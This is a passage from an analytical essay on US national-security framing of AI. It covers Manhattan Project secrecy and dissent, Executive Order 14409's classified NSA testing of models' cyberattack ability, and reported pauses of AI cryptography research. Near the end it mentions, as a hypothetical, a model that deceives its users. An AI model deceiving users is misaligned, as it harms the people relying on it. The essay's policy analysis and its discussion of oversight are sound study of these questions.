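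The mission is still a substantial research programme. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. Its funding source is disputed, and *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. If officials could pay for the mission out of other science budgets, Congress's refusal would matter less. The refusal is also weak evidence about the security claim, since appropriators turn down new budget lines for many reasons.

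### State AI laws and the argument from China

Congress gave a clearer answer when it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. He calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any oversight that would cause a month's delay.

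On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to strike it. Many opponents cared mainly about states' powers or protecting children online, and did not dispute that China was a rival. The vote therefore shows that the China argument could not override other concerns, as it could have if securitization had succeeded.

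Abiri also disputes the argument on its merits. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that a country that gives up its safeguards for speed loses them for much longer than it keeps the lead. A supporter of the moratorium could use the same figures to argue that even a small delay matters more in a close race. But that argument depends on state laws causing significant delay, and Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty.

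The administration then tried to bypass Congress with a December 2025 executive order, in which Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so supporters of preemption (federal law overriding state law) still needed judges or legislators to agree.

Supporters of preempting state AI laws have had to offer more each time in Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, which a safety group criticized for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.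 McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but unlikely to move quickly. Trading state powers for federal safety rules is ordinary politics, even if some negotiators talk about a race.

### Companies as speakers and audience

AI companies are an odd audience because they also make the claim. In their March 2025 comments on the White House's AI plans, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Abiri quotes both as examples of companies using national security to argue against regulation.

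The government needs the companies' cooperation because they own the leading models and employ the people who build them. Many have cooperated. Membership of the Genesis consortium, which is also open to universities and philanthropies, grew from about 40 organizations in July 2026 to around 70 in November. But joining is poor evidence that a company believes the country's survival is at stake, because membership may also bring customers and influence. A better test would be whether companies accept the security argument when it goes against their interests, as it did when the government issued emergency orders against some of them in 2026.

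### What the public accepts

Americans broadly agree that their country should lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 people surveyed in spring 2025 rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. RAND's researchers concluded that the public shares the administration's view of AI as a contest the country must win. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found weaker support. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. Only 12 percent thought the United States was ahead, while 36 percent thought China was, so the weaker support does not come from confidence that the race is won.

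Neither survey asked what people would give up for the lead. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey that did. Eighty percent of adults wanted the government to keep its safety and data protection rules for AI, even if that meant slower development. Only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats chose the rules, as did 79 percent of Republicans and independents. Yet 79 percent of adults also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, so the sponsor had no obvious interest in this result.

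Gallup's question did not mention China, and it asked about keeping rules, which is easier to support than adding them. A Fox News poll mentioned China in one of its answers. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten of the 1,001 registered voters interviewed in December 2025 favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China". But a respondent could choose the careful approach without accepting that China would then win.

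In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if this might hand China the lead. A majority did, Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, and more Republicans favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it. But an older poll by America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, suggests that wording matters. Support for restrictions weakened when the poll raised the prospect of China leading the world in AI, although those who wanted rapid development remained a minority.

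Opinion moves much further on weapons. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39 percent of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked what the United States should do if other countries developed them first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent. So the public does respond to a foreign threat when the question concerns a military capability that an enemy might use.

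In all these surveys, people choose between options written by pollsters. To find out whether talk of an arms race changes minds, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear it or not, then ask both groups about safety rules. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

The closest study is GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019. It randomly assigned Americans to read a call to stay ahead of China, a warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, an appeal to common humanity, or no article. The call to stay ahead barely changed participants' views. Only the warning about war had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 percent. However, the researchers had first told everyone, including those who read no article, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning.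 The experiment therefore cannot show how the idea of a race affects people's views by itself.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to judge possible regulations whose features varied. On average they favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones, but the researchers did not test whether describing AI as a race changed these preferences. In *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, bin Oslan (2025) used a design that would suit this question, giving 3,281 Americans different accounts of a potential conflict with China and measuring their support for civil liberties. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment on AI safety rules.

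### Distant threats and familiar products

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, suggests why a security claim might succeed with weapons and fail with state laws. He separates "low-AGI", the commercial systems that people use, from "high-AGI", which states develop for defence and intelligence. He draws on construal-level theory, the psychological theory that people think about distant things in abstract terms and nearby things in concrete detail. Engineers and customers who use a model every day can compare a frightening claim with their own experience. Hardly anyone has used a rival's secret military AI, so an alarming description of it meets little resistance. A government can also create that distance by moving AI development into classified programmes.

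The weapons poll and the Senate vote both fit this explanation. The China argument failed against state AI laws, which concern products that voters and their children already use. Max's example of success is the October 2022 US export controls on advanced chips. But a simpler explanation fits these cases equally well. The moratorium would have taken power from state governments, which have allies in the Senate, whereas much of the burden of export controls falls on foreigners.

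The 2024 recommendation is harder for Max to explain. AGI was about as distant from daily experience as a threat can be, and Congress still did not fund a race for it. He could reply that Congress accepted the threat but objected to the cost, which the planning committee makes plausible. In that case we can infer little about policy from low resistance, because people may leave a claim unchallenged without acting on it. RAND's survey is also evidence against his view. People who knew AI applications better cared more about American leadership and were no less worried about China leading. If familiarity made people resist talk of a threat, they should have been less worried. Max calls for studies of which attempts at securitization succeed, and this record is too small to settle that question.

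### Consent given in advance

These refusals may matter less than securitization theory suggests. Paul Roe distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate, on the assumption that an actor who lacks the first must still obtain the second. An American president often already has a formal mandate. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and later wrote other emergency powers in similarly broad terms. A president who applies such a law to AI relies on consent that Congress gave before the technology existed.

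Acceptance is difficult to withdraw. Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to build a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him, so the emergency continued even though Congress, the audience for the claim, had formally rejected it.

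Public opinion is an even weaker barrier. In the Fox News poll, only 11 percent of voters wanted the president to regulate AI, fewer than chose the industry, the states or Congress, but the president does not need voters' agreement to use a power the law already provides. The audience whose acceptance matters may therefore be a few officials and lawyers inside the executive branch, much as it was the party's inner circle in the communist regimes Wæver described. Unlike in those regimes, companies can sue and courts can strike down an order.

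Wider consent matters most when a measure is expensive. Trump could compare Genesis to the Manhattan Project on his own authority, but Genesis's director still had to ask Congress for money. An order that bars a company from releasing a model, or an outsider from reading a test result, costs the government very little, so wider consent matters less.

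## What secrecy did to dissent in the original Manhattan Project

In 2024, the commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program". The original project could proceed without public consent because hardly anyone knew it existed. The US Army ran it from 1942 to the end of 1946, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. In its official history, the Department of Energy calls the secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let managers make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations".

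Opponents of a second Manhattan Project argue in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent. This is partly true, but some of the scientists did object in time, and the secrecy continued after the war that had justified it.

### Who could know, and who decided

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, divided the work so that people knew only what their own jobs required, a practice called compartmentalization. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Many learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Groves also kept things from his superiors, and in *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, he recalls seeing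 no reason to report that work on a crucial component was going badly.

Investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of disclosure from the Manhattan Project, most of them apparently careless talk (Federation of American Scientists, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, 2014). In 1943 they traced a series of sermons about uranium 235 to a Bible college pamphlet. The project's own historians wrote that people kept quiet mainly out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. Much of the silence was therefore voluntary, which makes it hard to attribute it to the rules alone.

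In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee to advise on the use of the bomb and on postwar policy. Its eight members were nearly all civilians, and none sat in Congress. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes Groves as saying that the aim was less to get advice than to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. Those audiences could judge the decision only after the fact.

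Four senior scientists advised the committee: Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb. On May 31, Lawrence suggested demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, others replied that it might be a dud, or that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area. By the next day the committee had agreed to recommend using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

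### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Compton wanted more scientists to take part in the decision. On June 2 he briefed the staff of the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago on the committee's findings. The briefing set off a flurry of activity there, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. On June 11, seven of the staff, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a dissent.

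*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan could destroy the trust needed for an international agreement against nuclear weapons. It proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Under this proposal, the United States could then use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. The report also warned that secrecy would protect the country for only a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science.

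The dissenters' objection reached the Interim Committee in diluted form. On June 16, its four scientific advisers reported that their colleagues disagreed about using the bomb, and summarized the case for a demonstration (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*). But the advisers saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", even though they disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems. The committee sided with them on June 21.

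Leo Szilard, who had helped write the Franck Report, then appealed to the president. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, Truman was to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. The final version, dated July 17, was milder than Szilard's first draft. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard and several members of the laboratory's biology and health groups.

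Szilard sent his petition through official channels, and it carried a "SECRET" stamp. It went up the army's chain of command to Groves, who held it until August 1. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6. Someone later compiled lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, but the lists alone do not prove it.

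Secrecy less clearly explains why so few people objected. Oppenheimer had insisted on weekly meetings at Los Alamos where senior scientists could talk freely about their work, yet the organized dissent came from Chicago. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) offers a plausible reason: the project's main work had moved elsewhere, so the Chicago scientists had more time and distance to have second thoughts. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, testified at Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing that they began to think about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan (transcript in Polenberg, ed., *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002).

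No one can show that an open debate would have changed the decision. Franck's group doubted that Americans would support an atomic attack if they understood it, citing polls showing opposition to the use of poison gas. But in August 1945, Gallup found that 85 percent approved of the bombings. By then many people credited the bomb with ending the war, so we cannot infer from the poll what they would have said in July. Secrecy certainly kept the petition's readership tiny and stopped anyone outside the project from raising the question.

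### Civilian control with permanent secrecy

After Hiroshima, the scientists could argue in public. Many opposed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large role in running atomic energy, and backed a civilian alternative from Senator Brien McMahon. McMahon chaired the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), which questioned Groves in November. Groves warned that international control would require inspectors to go "into every man's house". Time reported that two Nobel laureates, Harold Urey and Irving Langmuir, then contradicted him. Urey thought inspection could work, and Langmuir said secrecy would not save the country.

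To help McMahon's bill, Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, asked the army to declassify it. The army agreed but censored parts of it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that the censors had removed purely political passages, including the warning that a surprise attack might ruin the chances of an international agreement. They also removed a sentence that appears to express fear that other nations would see the United States as "a nascent Germany". Some cuts had a plausible security purpose, such as the removal of references to thorium, a possible source of bomb material. But Wellerstein finds it hard to escape the idea that the reasons were mostly political. The censored version was released to the public in May 1946, while Congress was still debating the bill.

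McMahon's side won, and the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The act also created a category called Restricted Data for all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Officials normally have to classify a document to make it secret, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Congress had tightened the bill's secrecy provisions during debate in response to news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, changing a section on the "dissemination" of information into one on its "control".

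Congress turned secrecy from a wartime exception into permanent law by an ordinary vote. The scientists had assumed civilian control would bring more openness, but civilians could classify documents as readily as soldiers could.

International control failed at about the same time. At a cabinet meeting in September 1945, Stimson argued that there was no secret to give away because "the secret will give itself away". Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, disagreed, according to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945). The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record that in October James Byrnes, now secretary of state, agreed with Groves that it was too early to discuss cooperation. The following June the United States nevertheless proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities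 under an international body.

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Zaidi and Dafoe list excessive secrecy among the causes of the plan's failure, along with Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty and American domestic politics. In another, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance. Franck's group had predicted this kind of distrust, but Stalin wanted his own bomb, and a demonstration on a barren island might not have changed his mind.

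### Oppenheimer's clearance

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, anyone who wanted access to Restricted Data had to pass an FBI investigation of their character, associations and loyalty. An expert could hardly advise on nuclear policy without that access, and the government could withdraw it.

Oppenheimer's influence depended on his clearance. In 1949 he chaired a committee of advisers that opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance, citing his past communist associations and his stance on the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing, John Lansdale, a wartime security officer, described how his men had followed Oppenheimer and opened his mail. Several colleagues, including Fermi and Bethe, testified in his favour. Groves, who had cleared him during the war, said he would not clear him now under his reading of the new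 law. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearances, so they had to leave the room during secret testimony.

The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commission agreed by four to one. Most of the commissioners said they ruled against him because of his character and associations, not his views on the hydrogen bomb. His evasions about a wartime approach made on behalf of Soviet intelligence gave them real grounds to doubt his character. Still, other advisers had good reason to conclude that unwelcome advice could lose them their access. In 2022 the government vacated the decision, citing a flawed process.

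Access could also compromise experts who kept it. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, discusses a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson about experts who advised the government, campaigned publicly for arms control and worked privately for weapons makers. Citizens could not easily tell which role these experts were playing when they spoke.

### Safety work that outsiders could not check

People in the project worked on safety despite the secrecy. They helped develop health physics, the study of protecting people from radiation, which the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* counts among the project's scientific legacies. They also reviewed specific dangers. In 1942 Compton decided to build the first nuclear reactor under a sports stadium in Chicago without telling Groves or the committee of scientists overseeing the work. When they found out, they feared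 a runaway chain reaction in a crowded city. Groves and a group that included Lawrence and Oppenheimer spent several days checking before they concluded that the danger was small. The reactor ran safely that December. Although the review was real, people who lived nearby had no say in the risk and no way to check the reasoning.

The Atomic Energy Commission later used classification to hide past harm. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the project and then the commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains it. In April 1947 a commission official, Colonel O. G. Haywood, ordered staff to keep secret any documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Neither reason involved keeping information from an enemy. The public learned the full story only in the 1990s, when a presidential advisory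 committee investigated.

Fallout was harder to hide. After an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, scientists outside the government began to challenge official reassurances. Starting in 1958, volunteers in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth, which researchers tested for strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions. Thousands of scientists signed Linus Pauling's petition to stop the tests. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere. The Cuban missile crisis had given their leaders other reasons to negotiate, but the campaign had made testing a subject of ordinary political debate again. This was possible because people without clearances could measure fallout in milk and bones.

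### How well the comparison fits AI

The nuclear comparison is now common among American officials. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison helpful for drawing attention to concentrated power. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of a few AI companies decide whether to release models that could eventually help others harm millions. But she points out that harm from AI would come later, through the people who use the models, and that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to releasing a powerful technology to the public.

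In 1945 nobody outside the project could examine the bomb, whereas today millions of people use AI models, academics publish the models' failures, and competitors look for weaknesses in each other's products. This openness matters a great deal for dissent. Former employees can also take their worries to the public, as Aschenbrenner did. The government has no equivalent of Restricted Data for AI. It can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a company's research does not become secret just because it is dangerous.

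Private ownership also gives AI researchers and companies reasons for silence that the atomic scientists did not have. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that profit and financial engineering drive AI, and repeats a colleague's point that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. An AI researcher who calls for a pause may be risking the value of their own shares. Companies can also withhold test results and unreleased models as trade secrets, without invoking national security. A government that took over their work would therefore add official secrecy to existing commercial secrecy.

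Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence and a matching responsibility. That describes 1946 better than 1945, because the Chicago scientists had little influence while the army controlled their audience and much more once they could speak to senators and newspapers.

Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds, arguing that a historical case can serve as a warning even when it differs from the present one, and that its failures may be more useful than its successes. Her review includes Toby Ord's argument that Soviet spying defeated even the security at Los Alamos. Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, since rivals would probably be close behind and leave little time for it. This challenges Aschenbrenner's case for tight security as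 a way to buy that time. Hatz also complicates Szilard's story by reporting that he urged physicists before the war to keep their fission research secret. Katja Grace finds that his efforts probably contributed to the later censorship. But Hatz passes on a caution that all such lessons come from a project that happened only once.

### Apollo as an alternative

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accept that the United States should lead in AGI but want it to copy the Apollo moon programme instead of the Manhattan Project. They estimate that each programme cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, or $100 billion in today's terms. The army ran the Manhattan Project in secret to build one weapon, whereas Apollo was a public, civilian programme that produced technologies with many uses and paid for students' education.

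Their main argument is that secret military development would weaken public trust. People adopt a technology when they understand its risks and believe that the benefits are greater, and secrecy would feed the suspicion that a few people were gathering power for themselves. They cite nuclear power, which lost public support partly because people associated it with the bomb. They also fear that a Manhattan Project for AI would push China into a militarized race, whereas a peaceful scientific programme might not. Their version would fund safety research, teaching, energy supplies and civilian uses in health care and education.

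Apollo was a public programme, but it was also a Cold War race, and its managers were under pressure to hurry. In 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test. NASA investigated itself, but senators also held hearings, where Walter Mondale brought up a critical internal review of the spacecraft's manufacturer that NASA had not shared with Congress. Openness gave people outside the agency a way to force NASA to address the review, although it had not prevented the fire or led NASA to volunteer the document.

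CNAS (2025), a security think tank, rejects both the Manhattan Project and Apollo as models because AI has no endpoint like a bomb or a moon landing. This objection is fair for AI in general, but less so for the 2024 recommendation, which named AGI as the goal. A project's name also matters less than its rules. Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the fellowships and public reporting in his order are closer to Apollo. Chessen and Martell want the government to help test AI models for national security threats, but do not specify who outside the programme could see the results.

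## Secret testing of AI models by security agencies

Chessen and Martell wanted the government to help test AI models for national security threats. On June 2, 2026, President Trump arranged such tests in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and made them secret. The tests cover only a model's ability to attack computer systems. He gave the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's classified networks.

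Six months later, Axios and Reuters reported that the government was going well beyond the order. Both said officials had asked AI companies to stop some research on encryption, and Axios also reported that the administration had held back several models.

### Executive Order 14409 step by step

Trump began the order by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", then wrote that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". This is much weaker than claiming that the country's survival is at stake, so the order is not a securitizing move. The secrecy also broke no rule, since agencies classify information every day. Bigo's account of the daily work of security professionals fits this case better.

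Three officials had 60 days, until August 1, to set up the system: the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). They had to consult several others, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes civilian technical standards.

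| Step | Who acts | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Build classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks | The three officials | Yes, for the agencies |
| Decide when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | Yes, for the agencies |
| Ask whether a model under development qualifies | The developer | No |
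| Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days | The developer | No |
| Choose "trusted partners" who get the model early | The developer and the government | No |

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, who are supposed to use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Trump did not specify whether "access" means a copy of the model's weights or only the chance to send it questions, or what should happen if the tests show that the model is dangerous. The order gives officials no power to delay a release, and one clause states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

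The public can learn from the order that the tests exist and which officials run them. The order does not require those officials to publish the tests, the threshold, or the names or number of covered models. They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so outside experts may see results only if officials choose them. By contrast, Trump had asked for an annual report in his order on the Genesis Mission.

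The system also changes which safety evidence the government can classify. The government generally cannot classify the result when a company tests its own model for hacking ability, but it can when the NSA runs the same test on the same model, because the government has then produced the result. As testing moves from companies to the NSA, more of the evidence can become secret without any official deciding to suppress a particular finding. A company could still publish its own tests unless it had agreed to terms that forbid it. The order mentions "nondisclosure requirements" for the government's access but does not specify them.

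### Who checks the NSA's judgement

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for having the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside has both the access and the expertise to catch mistakes. The order requires the director to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but they all work for the same administration and cannot overrule the decision.

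This criticism depends on how one reads an ambiguous sentence. After describing the benchmarks and the threshold, Trump wrote that the NSA's director shall make "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists takes it to mean both. If it means only setting the threshold, the order has a different flaw, which is that it doesn't specify who decides about individual models.

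Many regulators both write and apply standards, but drug regulators, for example, do so under published rules that companies can challenge in court. Keeping the test secret is therefore a more serious problem than combining the two roles. If the NSA's benchmark missed an important kind of attack, a dangerous model would fall below the threshold and the government would never ask for access to it. Outsiders couldn't notice the error because they don't know what the test contains or which models took it. Researchers often find wrong answers and badly written questions in public AI benchmarks, and there is no reason to think secret ones have fewer.

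The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank or utility that gets a powerful model early can find its own weak points before attackers do, so being chosen is a considerable advantage. The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria and proposes using independent assessors with security clearances for the tests.

The NSA may also be a customer of the companies it judges. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* relays an Axios report, based on two unnamed sources, that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited that model to about 40 organizations because it could carry out cyberattacks. An agency that breaks codes could want such a model kept from the public for safety or to keep the advantage for itself, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the decision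 alone.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer encryption methods use different mathematics that experts expect to withstand future quantum computers.

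The NSA did not say what the companies had discovered or which systems it affected, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirming that his company had been "briefed on something". Prince said he could not give all the details, but advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common older methods.

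In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not mention any request to stop work.

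The press revealed that request. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article of December 6, VandeHei (2026) writes that the administration and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this work. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them paused it.

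According to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), all three companies paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The NSA was also considering new rules under which people in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, companies would have to limit what their customers could do, and the NSA would get a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

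VandeHei makes the Axios article's most far-reaching claim in only a few lines. He writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

| Claim | Evidence | Official or company response |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Public statements by three government bodies and two companies | Confirmed |
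| The government asked companies to pause research | Two unnamed sources in Geo News; VandeHei, who cites no source | The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not reply to Reuters; OpenAI referred it to the joint statement |
| The NSA may require clearances and a first look at findings | Two unnamed sources in Geo News | The same |
| The administration rejected or pulled back several models | VandeHei, who cites no source | None in the article |

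The pause is fairly well supported. The *New York Times* had also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped at the NSA's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to confirming it when he said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" claimed for itself the decision about "who sees what when" in this research.

The claim about rejected models is much weaker. VandeHei does not name a model or a company, or explain what "rejected" means. Officials may have forbidden a release, or a company may have delayed one after an unwelcome conversation. Under Executive Order 14409 a developer can refuse to take part, so a ban would need another legal basis. But a company can have good reasons to comply with a request it could legally refuse, since the government is a large customer and had already shown with its export order of June 12 that it was willing to use compulsion.

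### More review and less scrutiny

If these accounts are right, security officials have been stricter with AI models than the administration's public statements suggest. In Paris, Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety", and Trump presented his June order as a way to avoid regulation. Yet the NSA was apparently examining models before release, and officials were sometimes holding them back. This would count against the claim that national security framing always leads governments to neglect safety.

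Treating AI as a national security matter seems to have increased safety review in this case while shielding that review from outside scrutiny. The reviewers are government officials, the tests are classified, and the companies can face pressure not to discuss the results. VandeHei calls the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking". He may be right, but his readers have no test results, model names or official explanation to check his judgment against.

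It is harder to show that framing AI as a security matter caused the extra review. The companies found the weaknesses through their own testing before release and reported them. The government had also treated cryptography as a security matter long before it worried about AI. In the 1990s it tried and failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs. If human mathematicians had made the same discoveries, the NSA might well have asked them to keep quiet too. Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case". The episode is therefore weaker evidence of how officials would handle, say, a model that deceives its users. Rejections of models for reasons unrelated to encryption would be better evidence, if anyone could confirm them.

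The pause helps show whether companies accept the security argument when it goes against their interests. They reportedly stopped valuable research, which is a better sign of acceptance than joining the Genesis consortium. But they gave up less than it seems, because if all three paused, none fell behind the others, although all may have lost ground to foreign competitors. They also continued to disagree in public. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

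### The case for secrecy

A working method for breaking widely used encryption would be dangerous to publish because replacing the encryption takes time. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone, do not expect to finish replacing it in their own systems until the first half of 2027. Hospitals and local governments will probably take longer.

Some of the harm would also be irreversible. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can decrypt them. Better encryption protects future messages, but not copies that a foreign intelligence service has already stored. Keeping the method secret therefore protects old messages as well as new ones, but only until someone else discovers it.

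Intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. This fear is a reason to guard the findings and limit how many people know the details. It is a much weaker reason to hide the number of models the government has reviewed, since knowing that number would not help a thief break encryption.

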